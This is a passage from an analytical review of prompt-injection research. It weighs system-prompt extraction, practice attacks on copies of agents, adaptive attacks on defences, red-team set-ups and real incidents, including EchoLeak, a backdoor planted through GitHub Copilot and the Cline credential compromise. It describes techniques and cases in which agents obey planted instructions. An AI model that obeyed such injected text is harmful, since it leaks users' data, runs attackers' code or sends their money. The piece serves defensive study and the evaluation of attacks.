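Those results are weaker than they look, partly because the standard is agreement between attempts. Developers who use a model through a programming interface also normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had little hidden text to reveal. The paper graded 68% of the recovered prompts as containing only a basic identity and generic guidelines, and 2% as word for word. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer.

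Tests on finished products are more informative. Claude Code disclosed about 7,000 tokens of its instructions after one request. For products with known prompts, *Just Ask* scored how closely the recovered text matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores were 0.89 for Grok, 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI.

An attack can score high on similarity without recovering the useful details. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also counted how many of a prompt's structural keywords, such as technical terms and rules of behaviour, an attack recovered. They showed a web page containing an extraction request to each of six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, and could see only what the agent typed in response. Against one phone agent, an older method scored 74% on similarity but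 recovered no keywords. Li and colleagues' own method, which reconstructs the prompt section by section, recovered 77% of that agent's keywords, 4% of another's and between 17% and 35% from the other four.

The choice of measure also affects how well a simple defence appears to work. In *Just Ask*, telling models not to reveal their instructions lowered similarity by only 6% on average. When Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction on chatbots, similarity fell from 81% to 73%, but the share of keywords recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The loss of keywords would matter more to an attacker who needs the exact name of a tool.

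Li and colleagues also come closest to comparing attackers with and without the system prompt. On chatbots running GPT-4o, a later injection succeeded in 13.3% of cases without an extracted prompt and 76.7% with one. But the two payloads were worded differently, and the wording seems to have a large effect. An older extraction method recovered just 0.3% of the keywords, yet the reworded payload still succeeded in 40.7% of cases when that method's output was added to it. Knowledge of the prompt can't explain most of the increase from 13.3% to 40.7%, so the full 63-point gain greatly overstates the effect of knowing the prompt.

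Attackers can also use tools to extract a prompt. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes a tool whose definition includes a field for the agent's current instructions. Models trained to refuse direct questions about their prompt may still fill in the field, because filling in fields is a routine part of calling a tool. An attacker can install such a tool on their own copy of the agent, so the attack doesn't need a victim.

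### Practising on a copy

An attacker who has the same product as the victim can test payloads against the real system prompt without reading it. In *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows which agent the victim uses but not the victim's request, conversation history or other tools, and may not know which model runs the agent. The attacker installs the agent, invents users with varied requests, histories and tools, and trains a model to write attacks that work across these users.

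*Agent Hacks Agents* measures what such practice can achieve. Before each attack, a language model writes down why the attack should work and what result would disprove that explanation. The system then runs the attack, examines what the agent did, and keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations. The researchers tested Claude Code and Codex, each with three models, on three benchmarks. The system made 594 practice attempts on Claude Code and 634 on Codex, an average of about 68 for each combination of agent, model and benchmark.

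The attacker then got one attempt at each new case, with no feedback. Its average success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. The table breaks this down and compares it with the payloads published with each benchmark, which required no practice.

| Benchmark | Who attacks | Claude Code, after practice | Claude Code, published payloads | Codex, after practice | Codex, published payloads |
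|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | The user | 77.4% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% |
| DTap | The user or a third party | 47.6% | 48.6% | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| AgentDyn | A third party | 25.0% | 10.7% | 20.2% | 5.4% |

The AgentDyn rates are the most relevant to Maria's stranger. Practice more than doubled the success rate on AgentDyn but gave no advantage over the published payloads on DTap. Even the AgentDyn attacker reads the details of each new case before writing the payload, so 20% to 25% still overestimates how often a stranger who can't see the request would succeed.

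Success during practice poorly predicted success on new cases. In one combination, removing the component that checks the explanations for errors and gaps barely changed the success rate during practice (74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered the rate on new cases by 17.8 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues measured how much detailed feedback helps. They gave the second part of their auditor up to 50 rounds of revision on each of AgentDojo's 629 pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the target. The full version saw the agent's replies and a record of its actions, while another version saw only its own earlier payloads and whether each had worked.

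| Version | Success at the start | Success after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and actions visible | 48.0% | 79.2% |
| Only success or failure visible | 46.2% | 69.1% |

The attacker who saw only success or failure still made about three-quarters of the improvement. Hiding the agent's replies and actions therefore gives limited protection if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. Replacing the auditor's collection of sample attacks with a more general one had a larger effect, lowering the final rate to 49.6%. An attacker can assemble such a collection without knowing anything about the victim. Neither version represents an attacker with no feedback. The starting rates are closer to that case, but those payloads were also written for a known case.

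An attacker can also learn how a defence reacts. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that first rewrites an injected request using ten strategies. If none of the versions works, the attack revises them, making the wording less conspicuous if the defence detected or removed the request and more forceful if the model ignored it. Geng and colleagues tested the attack on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, with Qwen3-4B as the target. The last column gives average task scores, where 100% is perfect.

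| Defence | Method | Plain injected request | Adaptive attack | Task score with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspected injections | 11% | 86% | 74% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected injections | 37% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspected injections | 50% | 92% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | Trains the model to ignore injections | 4% | 21% | 58% |
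| DataSentinel | Blocks suspicious inputs | 26% | 45% | 55% |
| PromptGuard | Blocks suspicious inputs | 30% | 92% | 66% |
| PIGuard | Blocks suspicious inputs | 27% | 79% | 72% |
| AttentionTracker | Blocks suspicious inputs | 0% | 1% | 15% |

The table doesn't show how much of the increase comes from learning about the defence. The rate rose from 56% to 99% even with no defence to learn about, so repeated attempts and better wording must account for part of it. With N versions per strategy and K rounds of revision, the attack can make up to 10N + 20K queries per case, or 300 if both were ten.

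The attacker also knows a lot about each case, because GPT-5 could see the user's instruction and document when it wrote the injected requests. The stranger targeting Maria could run the same search on their own account with guessed requests and invented documents, but they would have to send her the result without knowing whether it suited her real requests and documents.

### Contact with the victim

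The stranger can learn some facts about Maria only from her or people around her. The stranger could first send her a harmless question and learn from the reply how she signs her emails, what she is working on and perhaps whether an assistant drafted the answer. Researchers have measured this kind of contact much less than prompt extraction. It is useful to the extent that it improves the stranger's guess about her requests, but it also gives her employer a sender's address to watch.

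*ContextLeak* studies a more intrusive form of contact, in which the victim installs a tool that the attacker has published. The tool's code normally receives the user's current request only if the agent passes it as an argument. Jia and colleagues therefore train a model to write a tool name and description that make the agent choose the tool and include its own context in the call. They target the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools.

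Jia and colleagues report that the attack remained effective when the victims' contexts differed substantially from those of the invented users, and when the victim's agent ran on a different model. A tool that Maria installs could reveal her request while her assistant is still working on it, which practice on a copy cannot do. But the attacker first has to persuade her to install it. By the time she does, the attacker may already have the private information they wanted and not need a second, better-informed payload.

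### What a copy can and cannot reproduce

| Part of Maria's context | What the stranger's own copy provides |
|---|---|
| The model | The same model, if the vendor serves one version to everyone |
| The vendor's default prompt | Its effects, and often some of its content |
| Standard tools | Their names, arguments and behaviour |
| The vendor's defences | Their reactions to each attempt |
| Her employer's custom instructions | Nothing, unless the employer has published them |
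| Her files, mail and history | Only invented substitutes |
| Today's request | Only guesses based on common requests |

The first four rows are facts about the product, so an attacker only has to learn them once and can then use them against every customer. If the stranger needs 68 practice attempts and then writes to 1,000 users, the practice adds less than a tenth of an attempt per target. The last three rows require separate work for each victim. That work makes most sense for an attacker who needs Maria's files in particular, since other attackers can add more targets instead.

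Testers should therefore usually let even a low-budget attacker practise on the standard product. They should show the attacker custom instructions or private files only when modelling an insider or someone who has put effort into targeting a particular victim.

### Updates, rate limits and monitoring

An attacker's knowledge of a product can go out of date. *Just Ask* describes its extracted prompts as a snapshot from January 2026 and says vendors may revise them at any time. A new tool name could break a payload that uses the old one, and a new model could respond differently to the same words.

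General explanations of why an attack works seem to stay useful for longer than its exact wording. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, explanations learned on one model and applied to another were on average 88% as successful as those learned on the target itself. This average covers AgentHazard, where the attacker is the user. Results varied widely, and explanations from MiniMax M2.7 succeeded only 43% of the time on Kimi K2.6, compared with 71% for Kimi's own. Moving explanations between Claude Code and Codex lowered success across the three benchmarks by 6 to 9 percentage points. Optimised text often fails to transfer between model families, but here the attacker writes a new payload from the explanation each time. A routine update probably changes less than a switch to another company's agent, so it may not hinder this kind of attacker much.

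Changes aimed at a known weakness are more effective. The same researchers designed fixes for the conditions their explanations identified, such as a missing check on whether a user is allowed to perform a privileged action. Together, the fixes lowered the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41 points. But the researchers tested them against attacks written beforehand, and an attacker with a copy of the updated system could start practising again.

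Rate limits and monitoring make it harder for an attacker to practice on a vendor's service. If a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag is 18% over 20 attempts, 50% over 68 and 95% over 300. An attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, but the vendor might link the accounts through payment details or similar wording. Li and colleagues point out that some extraction methods send bursts of simultaneous queries, which makes them easier to detect and limit.

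None of this affects an attacker who runs an open-source agent and an open-weights model on their own computer. If the agent is open-source and the model is hosted, the attacker can study the agent's code and tools unobserved, but the model's provider can still see the practice attempts. The provider can warn the agent's developer or suspend the account, possibly before the attacker has sent anything to a victim. Maria's employer is unlikely to see the practice, and its logs may contain nothing until the finished payload arrives.

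## What red teams are told, and what they find

A red team attacks a system so that its developer can find the weaknesses before a real attacker does. The team may consist of hired experts, contestants or automated programs. Organisers often give it information that Maria's stranger would have to get without help, such as the source code, the user's request or the reason an attempt failed. This tends to raise the measured success rate above what an outsider could achieve. Organisers also limit the team's time, attempts and choice of targets, which tends to lower the rate.

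### Google's email agent

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated red team that Google built to attack a hypothetical assistant that reads and sends email. The user mentions a private fact, such as a passport number, and later asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker wrote that email to make the assistant send the number to an outside address. The attacker doesn't know what the earlier conversation said, so Google scores each finished payload on many different conversations.

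*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's later tests on its Gemini models. It defines the attacker's aim as the highest average success across private data and user requests that the attacker doesn't know, which has the same form as U. The experiments leave less unknown than this definition does, because the 2,000 invented conversations in each scenario share the same system instructions and the same kind of final request. Only the earlier conversation and its secret vary, and the model always sees the payload. This attacker resembles someone who knows that Maria asks for a summary every morning and that her assistant will open the email.

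Three search methods generate the payloads. Two of them use the probability that the model will make the attacker's tool call, while the third, a version of TAP, uses only the model's output. Each method refines its payloads on some of the conversations, using between about 500 and 125,000 queries. Shi and colleagues then report how often each method's best payload works on 500 other conversations, each containing one hostile email. The result is therefore a success rate per attempt on a victim, after extensive refinement on other conversations.

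In every scenario, at least one attack method succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash in more than 70% of unseen conversations. Building a highly successful payload cost less than $10. Shi and colleagues picked the best payload using the same 500 conversations on which they measured its success rate. This inflates the rate by a few percentage points at most, because each method produced fewer than 20 candidates.

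Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks from this framework. The table compares the two models. In the rows for new payloads, the attacker practised on the model under test and tried to obtain a passport number.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payloads tuned on Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New payloads from TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New payloads from TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
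| New payloads from Actor Critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| New payloads from Actor Critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| New payloads from Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| New payloads from Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered the success of new attacks by an average of 47 percentage points, but the model looked much safer against the old payloads. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only those. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP still worked so well on the calendar.

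Tuning payloads on the defended model helped less reliably. In 16 of the 24 combinations of eight defences and three search methods, these payloads did at least as well as payloads tuned on the undefended model. In the other eight combinations they did worse, perhaps because the defence gave the search misleading feedback without making the model safer. A tester who tries only payloads tuned on the defended model can therefore miss weaknesses that those tuned on the undefended model would expose.

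Shi and colleagues focus on payloads that work in many contexts, since an attacker can build one with few resources and send it to many users at once. They leave out rate limits and monitoring so that their attack methods don't depend on any one product. They also test the model without the added safeguards in Google's products, so their attack success rates should be higher than those for the finished assistant.

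### Rates in system cards

Recent system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, report low success rates for prompt injection, but in different units. The news site The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

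OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are success rates for single attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on the model's three versions. Direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time on the Sol version. Direct attackers know more of the context, but these tests suggest the extra knowledge doesn't guarantee more success.

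The 3.77% is the chance of success per attempt, while the 2.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, so they describe very different levels of risk. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% chance per attempt would give a 44% chance of at least one success in 15, and a 2.0% chance over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt. The two companies used different tests, so this calculation doesn't rank their models. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments and don't estimate the chance of a breach in a real product.

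Zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A rate of zero can also mislead if the benchmark reuses attacks that people found on older models. In Google's experience, the success rate of such attacks can fall much faster than that of new ones.

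### Human attackers

The largest exercises with human attackers are public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked anonymised agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, each with a defined goal and success criteria. They could attack as the user or plant text in outside data. They saw the results immediately and could revise their attacks. The organisers added new goals and agent abilities each week.

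Hiding the agents' names made it harder to reuse tricks known to work on a particular model, but the feedback let participants learn about each agent anyway. Zhao and colleagues report that participants made 1.8 million submissions. The organisers turned the results into a benchmark, which they keep mostly private to limit overfitting and misuse. This also prevents outsiders from checking how much each attack depended on details of its scenario.

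*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, examines twelve defences, most of which failed once attackers adapted. The study also included a contest for human attackers, with ten models and five defences. Contestants wrote each payload for a specific pair of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo, and the organisers scored it on that pair. The contest therefore tested attacks only on cases the contestants knew.

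The contest's rules made the humans' job harder than that of the automated attackers in the same study. An entry won only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, and the shortest winning prompt on each challenge earned $200. The main results count only whether the agent completed the attacker's task, to match how the automated attacks were scored. Because the contestants were trying to get both tasks completed with the shortest possible prompt, these results may understate what they could have done if only the attacker's task had counted.

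*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) gave expert attackers nearly complete information. The paper's defence is a small model that deletes any text in tool outputs that looks like an instruction to an AI. The attackers received the source code and full details of an email agent with three tools, and they knew the user would ask for a summary of emails about the bank UBS. Only the defence's trained weights were secret. In each attempt, the attacker submitted one hostile email and then saw which parts the defence had removed. The attackers could also switch the defence off to see what worked without it.

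Das and colleagues chose this set-up to find failures of the defence that benchmarks might miss. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with the defence and 34.4% without it. The attackers found two methods. One broke up key words with punctuation so that the defence did not recognise them as instructions. The other, which appeared in only one of about 360 submissions, presented the instruction as a third party's compliance rule.

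The 2.8% is too high for Maria's stranger in one respect, because the attackers could be sure that an email about UBS would match the request. If only one in 20 of a user's requests concerned UBS, and the assistant ignored the email the rest of the time, the rate would fall to about 0.14%. The 2.8% is too low in another respect, because it counts early probes as well as finished attacks. An attacker who had already found the punctuation trick would probably do much better next time. Google avoids this problem by reporting only the best payload.

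An improved version, CommandSans*, cut the rate to 1.7%, but Das and colleagues trained it after the contest, so nobody had tried to adapt their attacks to it. The percentages for all three conditions are consistent with 355 attacks, which suggests that the researchers ran the same attacks each time. If so, the 34.4% is probably also too low for an undefended agent, because the attackers wrote many of those emails to get past the defence.

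### New scenarios in AgentBeats

The AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition held in March and April 2026, tested programs that write attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports that participants submitted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all running on the open model gpt-oss-20b. The organisers added a baseline program on each side. Participants practised on ten public scenarios, and the organisers scored their programs on 21 others they had held back. An attacker had up to ten rounds and could see everything from earlier in the battle, while the defender treated each round as a new conversation.

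"Held-out" means something different in AgentBeats than in Google's tests. Google fixed the payload before testing it on new conversations, whereas an AgentBeats program could revise its payload after each failure on a new scenario. The competition therefore measured how well an attack method works on an unfamiliar target that it can query. Maria's stranger can query only a copy of her assistant in this way.

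The new scenarios still changed the results. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post by the organisers, reports that two teams moved at least 13 places between the public and the held-out rankings. The team that fell had built a program that recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack, while the team that rose had chosen from a general set of techniques during the battle. Participants who practise on a public test can evidently learn its scenarios as well as general ways to attack.

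Lambda's post analyses 1,433 winning attacks, which it calls "clean" without defining the word. They are probably a filtered subset of the wins, so they don't give a reliable success rate. Jain and colleagues count 3,439 wins in 17,584 battles, or 19.6%, after excluding battles in which the defending program crashed or timed out. Under their strictest scoring, the total falls to 2,328 wins, or 13.2%. Dividing Lambda's 1,433 by the same number of battles would give 8.1%, less than half of the paper's main figure of 19.6%.

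Neither rate estimates real-world risk, because the organisers chose and revised scenarios partly for their difficulty. They wanted tests that separate strong attackers from weak ones, and aimed for success rates between 30% and 70% when the same model played both sides. They dropped an early scenario in which an attacker could find a hidden salary range by repeatedly halving the possibilities, because it rewarded persistence more than skill.

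### Attempts, feedback and skill

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning it often means that the attacker knows the defence, while in security it means that the attacker revises the attack after seeing the results. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of such revision in a separate experiment with three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attacked every model, including itself, five times in each of the 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles of up to 15 rounds.

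| Rounds allowed | Battles won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

The attack success rate was still rising at the limit on attempts, which Jain and colleagues set to save computing costs. A one-attempt test would have made all three models look almost immune. More attempts alone don't explain the increase, because 15 independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

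A smaller experiment tested the effect of feedback directly. Attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but none when they had no memory of them. A stranger who sends Maria 15 emails and gets no reply is in roughly the same position as the attackers without memory, unless they have practised on a copy first.

Success also depended on the attacking model. Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.1% and GPT-5.4 only 5.4%. A developer that tested only with GPT-5.4 would have measured less than a third of Opus's success rate on the same targets. A low rate can result from an attacking model's lack of skill or from its refusals, which Jain and colleagues note can limit what it finds. They therefore recommend using human red teams as well.

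The choice of scenario can reverse a comparison between models. In follow-up tests with Opus as the attacker, the defender had to protect a previous user's password in one scenario and reject a forged change to a paper's review scores in another. As the defender, Opus leaked the password in 38 of 60 battles and Gemini leaked it in 12. Opus always rejected the forged change, but Gemini failed to reject it in 47 of 60 battles. A red team that tested only one scenario would have picked the wrong model for a product that faces the other.

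Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks without letting the attacker revise them. The sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. The replays kept the original scenario, so they don't show how often the attacks would have worked with a different user request or different documents.

### Live channels in LivePI

*LivePI* tests attacks less persistently but in a more realistic setting. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with live accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet, because a simulation may not capture details such as account permissions or whether a message is delivered. The testers knew the machine's set-up and wrote goals to suit it, such as sending cryptocurrency or turning off the firewall. They did not use feedback to refine the attacks, and they ran each of the 169 cases once on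 each model.

The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Opus 4.6, attacks through email, local documents and public code snippets succeeded in one of 150 cases, but attacks through group chat and links to code repositories succeeded in 17 of 19. If the red team had tested only the first three channels, it would have reported a success rate below 1% for Opus 4.6 and missed 17 of the 18 successful attacks.

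Running each case once also gives only a rough idea of what a persistent attacker could do. *LivePI* uses ten email wordings for each of its five goals, and 20% of the email cases succeeded on GPT-5.3-Codex. An attacker who sent all ten wordings for one goal could expect two successes on average, although the successes may cluster in a few goals.

Zhao and colleagues then added a defence, and the attack success rate on GPT-5.3-Codex fell to zero. They had written seven of the defence's rules for this machine and its tests, so the defender had unusually good information about the attacker. They warn that the result doesn't show that the defence would protect systems in general.

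### Comparing the set-ups

The table separates success on a single attempt from success after several. A dash means that the exercise doesn't give that rate.

| Exercise | Known to the attacker | Feedback | New contexts in the final test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, TAP on Gemini 2.5 | Request, instructions and tools, but not the conversation | Model's output during practice | Yes, with a fixed payload | 54–95% | – |
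| Das and colleagues | Request and source code | What the defence removed | No | 2.8% | – |
| AgentBeats competition | The scenario's goal | Earlier rounds | New scenarios, but the payload could change | – | 19.6% within 10 rounds |
| Jain and colleagues, commercial models | The scenario's goal | Replies and scores | No | 0.3% | 11.4% within 15 rounds |
| Zhao and colleagues | The machine's set-up | None | No | 11–30% | – |

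The highest rates come from Google's exercise, even though it was the only one that tried a fixed payload in new contexts. Its attackers practised on the target model at length, and the contexts differed mainly in a part that the payload didn't need to predict, because it only had to make the model send whatever passport number was in the conversation. The exercises used different models, defences and goals, so the table can't show how much each feature of a set-up contributed.

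An organisation commissioning a red team should choose the set-up to suit its question. If it wants to find as many faults as possible, it should give the team source code and detailed feedback, as Das and colleagues did. If it wants to know how often an attack emailed by a stranger would succeed, it should finalise the payload before testing it on unseen requests and mailboxes.

### One attack, found thousands of times

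A red team's total number of successful attacks can be misleading too, because many of them may be the same attack in different words. He et al. studied this in automated red teams whose attacks are used to train a defence. They ran two attack writers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal. They then trained a separate copy of the model on the successful attacks from each and tested both copies with three other kinds of attack.

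| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs broken at least once | 33.4% | 68.8% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Highest success rate of the three new attacks after training | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. An attack writer, He and colleagues suggest, earns the same reward for repeating a successful trick as for finding a new one. If claiming that the user's task is already finished works once, for example, the attack writer reuses that claim on one task after another. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these assess wording. RL-Hammer's designers found, according to He and colleagues, that the program could satisfy these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

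The evidence that the larger collection was worse is fairly weak. The final test had only 40 pairs, so the two rates represent 11 and 19 broken pairs. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose those pairs because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method, but all three differences were only one or two pairs. Still, the results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence.

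He and colleagues looked for repetition more directly by having a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a set of basic techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques explained attacks from another source, a single family that imitates chat formatting. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages of training. Both programs kept finding successful attacks, but the new ones covered little more of the other source's techniques. The scores are only a rough measure of variety because they rely on one family of attacks and a language model did the grading.

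The winning attacks in AgentBeats came from many different programs, but their techniques overlapped. Lambda sorted the 1,433 attacks into ten groups. Four groups, containing 46% of the attacks, each won in several scenarios. One technique, inventing a prior approval, worked on both an expense checker and an industrial ordering agent. The other six groups were each concentrated in a single scenario. About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed, so blocking one version of an attack is weak evidence that a similar version will also fail.

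PIPETTE, He and colleagues' system, gives the attack writer an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that the collection doesn't yet cover. Its score on the other source's attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues then used a new training method to train agents on PIPETTE's attacks. Attackers who could revise their payloads about 250 times per case broke at most 10% of the 40 test pairs on each of three models. Because the training method changed along with the attacks, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more varied attacks.

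## Attacks on products in use

The best evidence about attackers outside the laboratory comes from researchers' demonstrations on live products and a few confirmed incidents. Scans of web pages and emails find many more planted instructions, but seldom show whether any agent obeyed them. In the best-documented cases, the attacker knew the product well and needed to know little about its user.

### A backdoor through GitHub's Copilot agent

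Maintainers of software projects can assign issues (bug reports or feature requests) to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which submits code changes for them to approve. On open-source projects, anyone can file an issue. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes an issue that politely asks for a web application to support Spanish and French. The issue also contains text that GitHub's website doesn't display but the agent receives. The agent added both languages and, following the hidden text, also added a backdoor in a file that reviewers rarely check.

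| What matters to the attack | How the attacker finds out |
|---|---|
| The project's code, and which feature would be plausible to request | Public |
| The formatting that GitHub allows in an issue | Public, in GitHub's guide |
| Which kinds of hidden text reach the agent | Testing on the attacker's own project |
| The agent's system prompt and the layout of its context | Asking the agent, on the attacker's own project |
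| Which internet addresses the agent can reach | Reading the log of a Copilot run |
| Whether the maintainer assigns the issue to the agent | Unknown in advance |
| Whether the maintainer notices the backdoor | Unknown, though the attacker can make it less likely |
| Whether the maintainer releases the changed version | Unknown in advance |

The table omits the user's request because the attacker supplied it, much as in the GitHub attack that Chang and colleagues describe. A test that shows the attacker the request is therefore realistic for this product.

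The remaining uncertainty was about what the maintainer would do, which the demonstration couldn't measure because Trail of Bits built the target application itself. The firm also reports no success rate for the payload. If maintainers assigned one in ten such issues to Copilot and approved half of the resulting changes without noticing anything wrong, a payload that always worked on the agent would compromise only 5% of the projects it reached.

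### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub's agent, is an office assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats. The research group Aim Labs found a flaw in it, EchoLeak, that put an attacker in almost the same position as Maria's stranger. The attacker sent one email. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, its payload made Copilot put private data into a web address. The employee's browser loaded that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

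*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the researchers knew from Copilot's web page which sites it could load images from. They learned by working with the product which links its filter missed, and that its injection detector let through instructions addressed to a human reader. They didn't know how Copilot's search ranked emails or what the employee would ask.

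Aim Labs wrote one long email with many sections, each headed with a common workplace topic, such as onboarding or leave, and each repeating the same instructions. This let the email match a range of questions without the attacker having to study the target and predict them. Ravia says an email on one subject has a relatively poor retrieval rate, because it matches only questions close to that subject. The instructions were to pick the most sensitive information in the model's context, so the email didn't have to name the data to steal. Knowing the employee's question in advance would have helped an attacker little, provided the question fell under one of the headings.

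Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no rate. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, but an employee who never asked Copilot about a covered topic would still have been safe. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here describes the product, since Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Ravia. Willison (2025) had already seen similar data-theft attacks in a dozen products, so the weakness was not unique to Microsoft.

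### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding tool with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to respond to every new issue on the project's GitHub page. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how the title of an issue could make this agent run an attacker's code. That code could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish updates.

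This attacker had to guess almost nothing. A public configuration file listed the model, its instructions and its tools, which included a command shell. The agent's task hardly changed from one issue to the next, and it read every new issue automatically, so it was almost certain to read the attacker's text. Khan tried his payload on a copy of the project, and Claude obeyed it in every attempt. The payload presented installing hostile software as a step the agent had to finish before its usual work. Hofer and colleagues found the same approach among the payloads that worked on GPT-5.

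Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive reply. Meanwhile, his test project was publicly visible. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue that someone opened on 28 January with a payload copied from Khan's tests. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, after Khan published his findings, and told him two days later that it had revoked every exposed credential, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed the OpenClaw agent on users' machines. Cline took about eight hours to replace it.

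The compromise is confirmed, but the intruder's intent is disputed, so the case is not a clear example of crime. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a bug hunter's demonstration, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the same account had probed another company's test project. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code. But OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the security advisory, attributes the release to an unauthorised party, and the users had not agreed to install a second agent.

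The size of the attack is also uncertain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a security blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. Downloads can include automated builds and repeated installations on one machine, so the attack may have affected fewer developers than the headline suggests.

### Fake payment sites and phishing emails

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security firm found on live websites in 2026. One site imitated a cryptocurrency platform, and the other posed as documentation for a Python library. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the second site targeted AI coding assistants looking for that library. The attackers chose a type of task without knowing any user's actual request. According to Mascellino's *Indirect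 Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), they also manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages. They still did not know whether any of those agents could make payments.

The payment requested on the documentation site was 0.0012 ether, worth a few dollars. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for that amount, so it provides no evidence that an agent paid. But OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says that the campaigns caused financial losses. A count of successful attacks based on such summaries would include one that the known payments don't support.

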